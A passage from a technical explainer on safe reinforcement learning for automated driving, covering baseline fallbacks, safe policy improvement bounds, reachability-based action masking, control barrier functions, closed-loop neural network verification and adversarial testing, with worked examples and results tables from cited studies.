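| Wait (baseline) | 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70, 0.73, 0.67, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | – |
| Turn now | 0.95, 0.60, 0.97, 0.65, 0.96, 0.62, 0.98, 0.61, 0.94, 0.66 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Creep forward | 0.74, 0.71, 0.75, 0.73, 0.72, 0.74, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.68 | 0.72 | 8 |

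Creeping forward wins the vote, although turning immediately has a higher mean. With a vote threshold of 0.5 and a minimum of 50 updates, the car creeps forward if both creeping and waiting have had at least 50 updates in this cell. If creeping has had only 20 updates, the car waits.

The condition on the mean matters when most networks predict a small gain and a few predict a disaster. Suppose eight networks gave an action a value of 0.75 and two gave it 0.20. The action would get eight votes, but its mean would be 0.64, so the car would wait.

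### Results at the junction

Zhou and colleagues trained the agent on more than 300,000 frames of driving, or about 30,000 attempts at the turn. They saved it at many stages of training and tested the saved versions with 1,000 attempts per test. They used the early versions as examples of unreliable policies.

A learned policy on its own did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 frames and stopped improving after about 200,000. The combined system beat the baseline at every stage, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. Since the baseline's success rate was below 67.2%, it must have failed in about a third of its attempts or more.

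The thresholds affected how often the learned policy acted. In the fully trained system, raising the vote threshold above 0.4 made the learned policy act less often and brought the success rate closer to the baseline's. At a threshold of 1 it never acted, because the share of votes would have had to exceed 100%. Changing the threshold below 0.4 made little difference, probably because the other conditions were stricter. Requiring a minimum number of updates improved the results, but a minimum above about 80 could make them worse.

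In one test drive, the learned policy was in control until the variance of the Q-values rose from 0.007 to 0.028 within 0.2 seconds, in a state that had received no updates during training. The policy would have accelerated to more than 5 metres per second, which might have caused a collision with a car turning left ahead. The baseline planner took over and braked almost to a standstill. Less than half a second later, the learned policy regained control and completed the turn.

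### What the lower bound rests on

Zhou and colleagues train each network towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, b(s′))

where b(s′) is the action that the baseline would take in the next state. A Q-value therefore estimates the return from taking one action and then following the baseline. The target contains no maximum, which removes one cause of overestimation.

If these Q-values were exact, the lower bound would follow from a standard result, the *policy improvement theorem*. Let V_b(s) be the expected return from following the baseline, and let π be a policy that departs from the baseline only when its action has at least as high a Q-value. Then

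V_b(s) ≤ Q_b(s, π(s)) = E[ r + γ · V_b(s′) ] ≤ E[ r + γ · Q_b(s′, π(s′)) ] ≤ … ≤ V_π(s)

Departing once does no harm, and applying the same argument at each later step shows that departing repeatedly does no harm either.

The agent has only estimates of these Q-values, and the same ten networks produce the estimates for both actions. If they overestimate the value of turning now or underestimate the value of waiting, the system can replace a safe baseline action with a dangerous one. If all ten networks share the error, their vote is unanimous. Choosing the action with the most votes also reintroduces some of the overestimation.

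Small errors can also add up. If the system overestimates its advantage over the baseline by up to ε at each of n departures from it, its expected return can fall up to n × ε below the baseline's. A five-second turn involves 50 decisions, so an error of 0.01 at each could lower the expected return by as much as 0.5, half the range between certain failure and certain success. The measured results were far better than this worst case, but they come from the junction where the agent trained.

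Even a valid bound would cover only what the reward measures, and the reward treats a crash and a stuck car alike. If the planner got stuck in 20% of attempts and never crashed, a combined system that got stuck in 5% and crashed in 10% would count as an improvement. The reported success rate also combines the two failures, so it does not show how many of the 5.2% of attempts that failed were crashes.

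The bound is also only as good as the baseline. A planner that expects other cars to continue straight at constant speed may fail when one turns or swerves. Handing over control in unfamiliar traffic helps only if the planner performs better there than the network does.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Research on *safe policy improvement* has produced proofs that allow for errors from limited data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) copies the baseline's probability of taking an action wherever the data contain too few examples of that state and action. For problems small enough for a table, the new policy then satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

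V_π(s) − V_b(s) ≥ − (4 · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here N is the number of examples required before the policy may depart from the baseline, V_max is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

For a toy junction with 100 states, eight actions, a V_max of 1 and the left-turn agent's discount factor, N would have to be about 10 billion for each pair of state and action to guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy loses no more than 0.1. The left-turn agent did best with a minimum of no more than about 80 updates. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports, from experiments on two benchmarks, that such bounds need huge amounts of data before they become useful.

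Scholl and colleagues also showed that a published safety proof for a related method does not hold. The proof assumed that uncertainty about the next state is never much greater than uncertainty about the current one. Their counterexample is a state that leads to many others with equal probability. Even if the first state appears often in the data, each of the others appears rarely. Similarly, a junction that a car crosses every day can lead to many situations that it has hardly ever encountered.

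*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extended the theory to neural networks that learn by interaction and tested its method on Atari games. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a set of network weights as safe before any update and keeps later updates within that set, but its tests used simple grid worlds.

### From the simulator to a test car

The Tsinghua group developed several versions of the idea. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets the learned policy intervene only when the rule-based planner seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) trains several models of how traffic develops and judges each candidate policy by the lowest return that any model predicts. In the junction example, the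 lowest values are 0.67 for waiting, 0.60 for turning now and 0.68 for creeping forward, so this rule would also select creeping. The 2023 paper assumes that the planner's most cautious policies can avoid failure in unexpected situations, and it excludes cases where a crash is inevitable.

The version tested on a real car is called *dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, and that more training never made it worse. The team tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, including at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* (2023), large-scale tests on open roads were still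 to come. The demonstration on one vehicle shows that the system can run outside a simulator, but it provides far too little driving to measure how often the switch to the baseline planner fails to catch rare errors.

### Comparing each policy with the one before

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the lower bound to training updates. Its agent, developed at Tongji University, replaces its current policy only if there is high confidence that a new one is better, a rule known as *high-confidence policy improvement*.

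They evaluate the new policy on drives recorded with the old one, using *importance sampling*. For each drive, they multiply the return by

∏ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

taken over all its steps. If the new policy was twice as likely to produce the recorded actions, the drive counts double. They then resample these weighted returns 2,000 times to find a value that the new policy's average return should exceed with 90% confidence. If this value is higher than the old policy's estimated return, the agent adopts the new policy. Otherwise it collects more drives and tries again.

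This test does not use the critic's value estimates, so a critic that overrates a dangerous action cannot make the policy pass. But the test depends on what the recorded drives contain. The agent collects 39 drives per round and uses 26 for the test. If one drive in 100 ends in a crash, there is a 77% chance that none of the 26 includes a crash, and resampling cannot add one. The test also measures average return, so a policy can pass while getting worse in a rare situation.

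A 90% confidence level does not guarantee steady improvement over many updates. If ten new policies in a row are slightly worse than the current one, and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Hu and colleagues found that a higher confidence level made improvement more stable but slower.

Hu and colleagues simulated two emergencies: a truck cutting in 15 metres ahead, and a car 10 metres ahead braking at 8 m/s². Their trained agent avoided a collision in all 100 runs of each. A standard PPO agent succeeded in 80% of the truck tests and all of the braking tests. The rule-based planner succeeded in 27% of the truck tests and none of the braking tests. This planner is also their agent's fallback in everyday driving, so a guarantee that the agent does no worse than its fallback would not protect against a collision in the braking emergency.

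### Returning control to the network

The *Simplex* architecture, an older design from control engineering, switches to a verified baseline controller if the next action could lead to a state from which that controller can no longer guarantee safety. It doesn't compare estimated values. In the traditional design, the baseline then stays in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, added a way to retrain the neural network and give control back to it.

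One of their examples is a small simulated rover that drives towards a target among fixed obstacles. Its baseline controller brakes to a stop, then turns to a safe heading. The system simulates each action one step ahead and switches to the baseline if the nearest obstacle would be closer than

0.21 + v² / (2 · 1.6)

metres, where v is the speed in metres per second and 1.6 m/s² is the maximum braking. This rule uses the full braking distance, unlike Ford's time-based thresholds. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the limit is 0.41 metres. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

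While the baseline is in control, the network continues to propose actions. The system simulates their effects without carrying them out, gives unsafe ones a large penalty and retrains the network on the results. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took over in 456. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting points:

| Network | Runs with an unsafe proposal | Runs that reached the target |
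|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 865 |
| After about 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |

Extending the original training by 3 million samples helped less, presumably because those samples were not concentrated on the situations where the network had failed. As with Ford's agent, retraining reduced unsafe proposals but did not eliminate them.

Another experiment by Phan and colleagues supports Ford's decision to store rejected actions with a collision penalty. They trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum. When they replaced each unsafe action with a safe one and trained only on the replacement, the networks later proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. Without a penalty for unsafe actions, a network can become dependent on the component that corrects them. When they trained on the unsafe action itself, with a penalty, the networks proposed no unsafe actions in testing.

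The safety guarantee holds however wrong the network is, because it depends on the baseline controller and the model used to check each action. For the rover, the check needs only the braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle, since the obstacles do not move. In traffic, the check would also have to cover everything other road users might do before the car reached safety.

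## Munich's lane-changing agent: allowing only actions proved safe

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built such a check for motorway traffic. Before their agent acts, a program calculates every position the surrounding vehicles could occupy over the next few seconds. The agent may then choose only among actions that avoid those positions. The program does not use the network's outputs, so if they are wrong, the agent may choose a slow or pointless action, but not one the program has ruled out.

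The calculation relies on *reachable sets*. A vehicle's reachable set contains every state it could be in at a given time, from its present state, with any steering, braking and acceleration within assumed limits. The area of road it could cover in those states is its *predicted occupancy*. The exact set is impossible to compute for a realistic vehicle, so the program computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. The larger set leaves out no state the vehicle could reach within those limits, but it treats some free road as occupied.

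Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated the method before the learning agent existed, in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. The check runs while the car drives and covers only the car's current situation. Proving the whole policy safe in advance would require covering every possible traffic situation and repeating the proof after every training update, as Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*.

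### One decision, step by step

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, combined the check with a learned policy. The agent can change to the left lane, change to the right lane or continue in its own. A fourth action, a cruise control that provably keeps a safe distance, is only for emergencies. Each decision has six steps:

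1. The program predicts the occupancy of every nearby vehicle for a series of short time intervals. It includes all movements that physics and traffic rules allow, so it leaves out reversing on a motorway, for example.
2. It discards actions that would take the car off the road.
3. For each remaining action, a conventional planner generates many possible paths, up to 2.7 seconds long, and selects the best one that the car can physically follow. It then adds an emergency stop to the end of that path.
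4. The program rejects the action if the path or the stop overlaps a predicted occupancy in any interval.
5. The agent chooses among the actions that are left.
6. If none are left, the cruise control takes over.

Step 3 includes the emergency stop only to prove that the car could still stop safely at the end of the path, and the car never carries it out. Without this check, a path could be free of collisions for 2.7 seconds and still bring the car too close to an obstacle to stop, which was the weakness of Mobileye's one-second planner.

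In step 5, the program sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescales the others. If the network gives 70% to changing left, 20% to continuing and 10% to changing right, and the program rejects changing left, the agent continues with probability two thirds and changes right with probability one third.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument for why this works. If the car starts in a state with at least one action proved safe, and every such action leads only to states that also have one, then by induction the car never runs out of safe actions. The paper uses the term *provably safe reinforcement learning* for methods that guarantee safety both during and after training.

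### A one-lane example

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The example stays in one lane, so the agent chooses only between four accelerations, each lasting one second. The maximum braking of 11.5 m/s² and the reaction time of 0.32 seconds come from the lane-changing study.

If the car ahead brakes fully, it travels 14.25 metres in that second and slows to 8.5 metres per second. If it keeps its speed, it travels 20 metres, and if it accelerates, it travels farther. Its rear bumper will therefore be at least 74.25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's present position. Only this near edge of the reachable set matters to a car behind.

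At the end of the second, the ego vehicle must still be able to stop in time. The study's formula for the gap this requires is

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2·a) + v_f·t

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l that of the leading car, a the maximum braking and t the reaction time.

| Acceleration | Speed after 1 s | Smallest gap after 1 s | Gap required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 32 m/s | 43.3 m | 51.6 m | rejected |
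| 0 | 30 m/s | 44.3 m | 45.6 m | rejected |
| −2 m/s² | 28 m/s | 45.3 m | 39.9 m | accepted |
| −4 m/s² | 26 m/s | 46.3 m | 34.6 m | accepted |

If the network greatly overestimates the value of accelerating, the agent still has to brake. If it overestimates the value of braking harder, the car slows down more than necessary. Neither error causes a collision, because even if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the ego vehicle can brake gently for a second, react, brake fully and stop with about 5 metres to spare. Usually the car ahead will not have braked, and the next calculation starts from its actual position.

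### Results on recorded motorway traffic

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used drone recordings of German motorways. In each scene, they replaced one vehicle with the agent and gave the agent about 12 seconds to reach that vehicle's final position. They tested two types of network, one with a memory of earlier moments.

| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no check | 0.8% | 97.1% |
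| Network with memory, no check | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Plain network, with check | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory, with check | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The check eliminated the collisions that the agent caused, but the agent then missed many more of its goals. It drove at almost the same average speed as the recorded human drivers, so it probably missed goals because the check blocked lane changes. The recorded drivers had sometimes followed other cars more closely than the safe distance allows, which the agent could not do. The study tested lane changing fairly lightly, since the recorded drivers changed lanes only about once in ten scenes.

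Other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the agent did, so they could hit it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues left such collisions out of the results.

Agents trained with the check collided in 23% and 27% of tests when it was switched off, compared with about 1% for agents that had never used it. The check had kept them out of dangerous situations throughout training, so they had never received the penalties that would have taught them to avoid those situations. The pendulum networks of Phan and colleagues came to depend on correction in the same way. Agents trained without the check and then tested with it reached the goal in 87% of scenes and caused no collisions. A developer who trains only in simulation could therefore add the check after training.

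Doing so would also save computing time. With the check, each training step took about 49 times as long, because the program had to test every action. But the agents needed only a third as many steps, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

### Correcting a whole trajectory

A short list of actions limits what the agent can do. In the later system described by Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, the network proposes two seconds of steering and acceleration, and the program changes this plan as little as it can. It minimises

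Σ ‖u_k − u_k,RL‖²

where u_k,RL is the network's proposed control input at step k and u_k the corrected one. The corrected path has to stay clear of all predicted occupancies and end in an *invariably safe* state, from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

The predictions rest on several assumptions about each vehicle, such as a maximum acceleration, a limit on speeding and a duty to keep a safe distance. A position counts as reachable only if it is consistent with all of them. If a driver breaks an assumption, the program relaxes or drops it for as long as the violation lasts.

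Every 0.4 seconds, the system looks for a new safe path. If there is none, the car follows its fail-safe plan, which is to continue along the previous path, already verified to its end. If the car reaches that end and still has no safe path, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as possible, without any guarantee of safety.

Wang and Althoff first tested the check on random actions, which are about as bad as a network's choices can get, and the car caused no collisions. They then trained an agent with the check, and it never caused a collision or left the road. An agent trained without the check crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training.

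The average calculation took 473 milliseconds, longer than the 400 available between plans. Wang and Althoff note that more efficient code could make it faster.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

The lane-changing study *masks* unsafe actions, removing them before the agent chooses. *Replacement*, the method in Ford's check, lets the agent choose first and substitutes a different action if the choice is unsafe. *Projection*, the method in Wang and Althoff's system, substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

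In the one-lane example, suppose the network selects an acceleration of 2 m/s². With masking, the agent would have to choose −2 or −4 m/s² from its list instead. A fail-safe controller might replace the action with full braking at −11.5 m/s². Projection would give about −0.4 m/s², the mildest braking that passes the test. But projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious one between "change left" and "continue".

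The method used to exclude unsafe actions also affects training. With masking, the maximum in the Q-learning target covers only safe actions, so overestimating an unsafe action's value cannot raise the values of earlier states. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the agent gets a disproportionate share of its experience there. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones spreads the experience more evenly, but makes it harder for the agent to practise what it has learned.

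Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in their 2022 survey, using five learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and drone. All three methods were safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved the results further. Neither task involved other vehicles, so the ranking may differ for driving.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes differentiable safety checks, which make it possible to calculate during training how a small change in the proposed action would alter the corrected action and therefore the reward. Simple projection can block this signal. If it changes proposed accelerations of 2 and 3 m/s² to −0.4 m/s², both earn the same reward, so training on that reward does not shift the network toward the smaller value.

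### Control barrier functions and SOAR-Flow

Another way to define safe actions is to limit how fast a safety margin may shrink. A *control barrier function*, h, measures that margin. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a car following another, Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, subtracts the gap that braking requires from the actual gap. When a controller acts in separate steps, the condition for a safe action is

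h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

where the decay factor ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. With ρ = 0.9, a margin of 10 metres may shrink to 9 metres in the first step and 8.1 in the second. It gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero.

Checking this condition one step ahead takes less prediction than calculating where every vehicle could be in two seconds. However, Wang and Althoff found that Wang's version became less safe as the planning horizon grew. That version assumes that the car ahead may brake fully at any time, but not that another car may change lanes.

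*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SOAR-Flow, which applies barrier functions to a policy that continues to learn while it drives. Its network proposes a target point up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side. A conventional controller plans how to reach the point, and a filter checks that every predicted step satisfies the barrier condition. The plan must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the car safe. If the plan fails either test, the filter searches for a different target point, such as one that leads around an obstacle.

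The policy first learned from recorded drives, then trained for a million steps in the MetaDrive simulator with the filter on. To limit overestimation, training uses a variant of conservative Q-learning that stops lowering an action's value once it falls to the return achieved in the recordings. The training target is computed with the next action as corrected by the filter, so Q-values estimate the return from what the car would actually do.

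In the table, a safe success is a drive that reaches its destination without a safety violation. Li and colleagues measured safe successes with the filter switched off. The last column gives the share of decisions that the filter corrected when it was on.

| Policy | Safe successes | Decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded drives | 70% | 3.3% |
| Further training on Q-values alone | 42% | 37.1% |
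| Gaussian-DSAC, an earlier learning method | 96% | 2.7% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.7% |

Training on Q-values alone made the policy much worse than the imitation policy it started from, which suggests that it learned to exploit errors in those values. The filter also did not prevent every violation. Even SOAR-Flow accumulated a small average safety cost of 0.18 during training.

Li and colleagues then trained a small uncrewed ground vehicle, starting from 24 human demonstrations. They tested it on a bend it had never driven, with two obstacles. The learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with its filter off. A fixed controller with the barrier condition built in succeeded in 17 of 20 and touched an obstacle in one recorded run. The difference of two attempts could be chance, but the contact shows that a barrier condition does not guarantee safety on a real vehicle.

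### How model error erodes the guarantee

The filter predicts the next state with a model of the vehicle. If the real margin can turn out up to ε lower than the condition requires, the guarantee weakens to

h(t) ≥ ρᵗ · h(0) − ε · (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.02 per step and a starting margin of 1, the margin is still at least 0.22 after 10 steps. After 18 steps the lower bound is just below zero, and in the limit it approaches −0.02 / 0.1 = −0.2. At that value, the filter requires the car to recover 0.02 per step, which is the most the error can take away.

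This is the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and goes in the same direction. If h is in metres, a designer could compensate by requiring an extra 0.2 metres of clearance, but only if the maximum error is known. The bound also covers only the moments at which the controller acts, not the time in between.

A decay factor closer to 1 makes the car approach the boundary more slowly but lets more error build up. With ρ = 0.99 and the same error per step, the limit is −2.

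In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) measured the effect of model error. They used a computer-checked proof to restrict a simulated cruise control to safe actions. When the simulation matched the model, the agent did not crash from any of 12,848 starting positions, while an ordinary Q-learning agent crashed from more than 10,000. When they randomly disturbed the distance between the cars with a probability of 5% per step, the agent crashed from three to seven starting positions, depending on how long it had trained. At 50%, it crashed from 41. The agent stored its Q-values in a table, so no neural network contributed to these crashes.

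Fulton and Platzer's system also compares the observed motion with the model's equations. When the two disagree, it lifts the restriction on actions, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. In one version, the agent then learns to return to situations that the model describes, which reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof depends on correct perception. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 10 centimetres in the car's own position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed. But if the sensors miss a vehicle completely, that vehicle has no predicted occupancy, and the program may approve a path straight through it.

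Other drivers have to stay within the assumed limits and, in most versions, obey the law. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting property *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow the traffic rules. This is weaker than never being in an accident, and it would not protect a passenger from a driver coming the wrong way down the motorway. In Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, 11.5% of runs ended in a collision that another vehicle caused, partly because the recorded vehicles could not react.

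The model of the vehicle has to be accurate, including how hard it can brake. In the one-lane example, suppose rain has reduced the maximum braking of both cars to 6 m/s², but the program still uses 11.5 m/s². It would still allow gentle braking at 2 m/s². If the car ahead then made an emergency stop, the ego vehicle would need about 10 metres more room to stop than it had.

The car also has to start in a safe state. Wang and Althoff found that about 16% of their recorded scenes began in a state for which the program could not find a safe plan, and they removed these scenes before training. The simplified calculation may have missed a safe plan for some of these states. A car in real traffic can't skip such moments, and another driver can create one at any time by cutting in too closely.

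### Caution and late interventions

Assuming a wider range of behavior from other drivers makes the safety guarantee more reliable but leaves the agent fewer permitted actions. At a busy junction, a program that accounts for everything other drivers might do may approve only standing still. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff acknowledge that their agent drives more cautiously than people do in dense traffic. In an extreme case, Fulton and Platzer's cruise control avoided every crash in the accurate simulation, but from at least 96% of starting positions it fell so far behind that it lost the car ahead.

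Interventions can also come late. A check that assumes the car can brake very hard can intervene as late as the last moment, so its interventions are rare but violent. If it assumes only gentle braking, it has to intervene earlier and more often.

One solution is to keep the strict check and train the agent to avoid triggering it. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, tried this at simulated junctions with blocked views. Their check assumes that a car just out of sight is approaching at top speed, that visible cars on the crossing lanes accelerate and that the car in front brakes to a stop. It also allows for large errors in measured distances and speeds. An action passes if, after taking it, the ego vehicle could still stop before the crossing point or clear it with half a second to spare.

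The agent earned 1 point for crossing and lost 1 point if the check intervened. Like Volvo's later truck agent, it learned the whole distribution of returns and trained with many levels of risk aversion. An engineer can therefore make the agent more or less cautious without retraining it.

The table shows results for one setting, with noisy sensors and mostly uncooperative drivers. Interference is the sum of squared emergency jerks per drive, which measures how abruptly the check changed the car's acceleration.

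| Policy | Crossing time | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, fastest safe action | 7.8 s | 92 |
| Deep Q-network | 21.4 s | 14 |
| Adjustable agent, set for speed | 8.8 s | 43 |
| Adjustable agent, set for comfort | 11.1 s | 26 |

No policy had a collision in the 30 test scenarios, because all of them used the check. Kamran and colleagues report that, overall, the agent had 83% less interference than the rule-based policy and crossed about 8 seconds faster than the deep Q-network. They describe it as slightly slower to cross than the rule-based policy, but it took roughly 50% longer when set for comfort.

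The deep Q-network received the same penalty for interventions but became so cautious that it took nearly twice as long as even the adjustable agent set for comfort. A penalty alone may therefore just make the network overcautious instead of the check. But a penalty can still make the network less dependent on the check. In Wang's motorway tests, an agent trained with a barrier-function check collided in 29% of scenes once the check was off, compared with 4% when Wang had also penalised corrections during training.

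SOAR-Flow also uses a second network to estimate how often the filter will have to intervene after a given action, and the policy learns to avoid actions with high estimates. A car that takes a good position before the first obstacle may then not need a correction at the second. Without this network, the filter corrected 2.0% of decisions instead of 0.7%. When the policy was not trained on the corrected actions, the filter corrected 5.0%, more than for the original imitation policy.

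As the predicted number of corrections falls, training gives less weight to the filter's choices, so the policy can find better solutions than the filter's. On a figure-of-eight course, the ground vehicle took 15.4 seconds with its filter off, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller, and kept slightly more distance from the obstacles. But its policy had trained on that course, and the simulated tests also used road layouts from training. Li and colleagues report no correction rate for the unfamiliar bend, where the policy is most likely to need the filter.

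## An emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning: proving properties of the network

The Munich check has to run at every decision because it does not use the network's weights. If developers could prove before the first drive that a network always brakes in time, they would not need such a check. The proof would also cover distances and speeds that never occurred in training, where approximation error is most likely.

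Tran, Cai and colleagues attempted this for an emergency brake in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019). They calculated every state that the network and the car together could reach from a given range of starting states. This method, called *closed-loop verification*, accounts for how the network's output changes the car's speed, which in turn changes the network's next input.

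### The brake and the property

The controller is a small network that takes the car's speed and its distance from a stationary vehicle ahead, and outputs a braking force. It has two hidden layers, with 50 and 30 rectified linear units. Tran and colleagues trained it for 1,000 episodes in the CARLA simulator with DDPG, the actor-critic method from the Hopper experiments. In each episode, the car started about 100 metres from the vehicle, travelling at 90 to 100 km/h. The reward penalised collisions and stopping too far from the vehicle. In one test drive, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.55 metres per second and stopped 1.9 metres short of the vehicle after 8.5 seconds.

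CARLA is too complex to analyse directly, so Tran and colleagues replaced the simulated car with a linear model that advances in steps of 1/15 second:

d′ = d − v/15

v′ = v + u/15

Here d is the distance, v the speed and u the acceleration. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts braking force and speed into acceleration. In a comparison drive, the model followed CARLA closely.

They wanted to prove that the time to collision, calculated from the current speed and acceleration, always exceeds the time full braking would take to stop the car. In CARLA, stopping from a speed of v metres per second takes about v/12.5 seconds, or 2 seconds at 25 metres per second. While the property holds, full braking would still prevent a crash.

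### Carrying a set of inputs through a network

An invented network with two rectified linear units shows how such a proof works. Its input x is larger when the danger is greater, and its output y is the braking command, from 0 for none to 1 for full:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is at least 0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 3. The second unit switches on at x = 1, so there are two cases. Below 1, h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at least 0.5. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

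A method that needs less computation tracks only the range of each unit's values. h₁ lies between 0.5 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and 3 − 0 = 3. This *over-approximation* contains every output the network can produce, but also outputs from impossible combinations, such as h₁ = 0.5 with h₂ = 2. Because the range extends below 0.4, the method can't prove the property, even though the property is true.

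The proof succeeds if we split the range of x into five pieces, each 0.5 wide, because the same method then gives a lower limit of 0.5 for every piece. But with five pieces per input, we would have to check 25 combinations for two inputs and nearly 10 million for ten.

Tran and colleagues used *star sets*, which describe every value in the network by a formula in the same underlying variables. This preserves the relationship between h₁ and h₂, so the x cancels. The exact version splits the set wherever a unit could be either on or off, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. A faster version merges the pieces into a single box after each time step.

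Older methods lost the link between braking force and speed, which are both inputs to the second network. Their sets of reachable states became too large to be useful after two time steps. With star sets, the calculation stayed accurate for 50 steps. The exact version took 14 minutes, and the faster one took under 2 minutes.

### What the proof covers

For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, Tran and colleagues proved the property for 60 steps, or 4 seconds. They then searched for the highest starting speed at which they could prove it for 50 steps. The last column of the table is calculated from their braking figure and the shortest distance in each range.

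| Starting distance | Proved up to | Full braking would suffice up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The two columns may differ because the network brakes too late. It started every training episode about 100 metres away, so it had little experience of high speeds at short distances. But the difference could also come from over-approximation, or from the property itself, which requires more than avoiding a crash. The method can only return "safe" or "uncertain", so the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

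The proof also covers only 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds, while the car in the test drive took 8.5 seconds to stop. Full braking would still work at the end of that period, but nothing guarantees that the network will brake hard enough afterwards. The braking figure of 12.5 m/s² comes from the simulator and is higher than a good real car can reach, so the proof would not apply to a real car without new measurements.

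Tran and colleagues also tested four cruise-control networks in a scenario where the car ahead slows down. They divided that car's possible starting positions into ten ranges and tried to prove for each range that the cars would keep a safe distance for 5 seconds.

| Hidden neurons | Ranges proved safe | Average time per range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 of 10 | 4 min |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 5 min |
| 140 | 7 of 10 | 8 min |
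| 200 | 5 of 10 | 46 min |

In the unproved ranges, random simulations found no violation. The larger networks may therefore be just as safe there, but harder to prove safe.

### An adversary in the car ahead

Simulation can't settle such cases, because it tests one drive at a time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from *falsification*, a search for an input that violates the property. One crash disproves the property, but the property could be false even if the search finds none. Still, falsification doesn't need a simplified model of the network, so it works on networks too large to verify.

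A good search deliberately targets dangerous situations. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that drove the car ahead and tried to provoke a collision from behind. Its reward was one divided by the time gap to the following car, so the reward rose as the gap shrank. The adversary could drive at 12 to 30 metres per second, brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². These limits were meant to ensure that the following car could always avoid a collision.

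The network controlling the following car had learned by imitation to keep a two-second gap. The car never crashed in ordinary simulated traffic, but when Kuutti and colleagues trained five new adversaries against the network, the car crashed an average of 800 times in 2,500 drives.

They then retrained the network against several adversaries at once that each kept adapting, and added a penalty for departing too far from the network's original driving. The table shows the results against five previously unseen adversaries.

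| Adversaries in retraining | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 800 |
| 1 | 1,150 |
| 5 | 456 |
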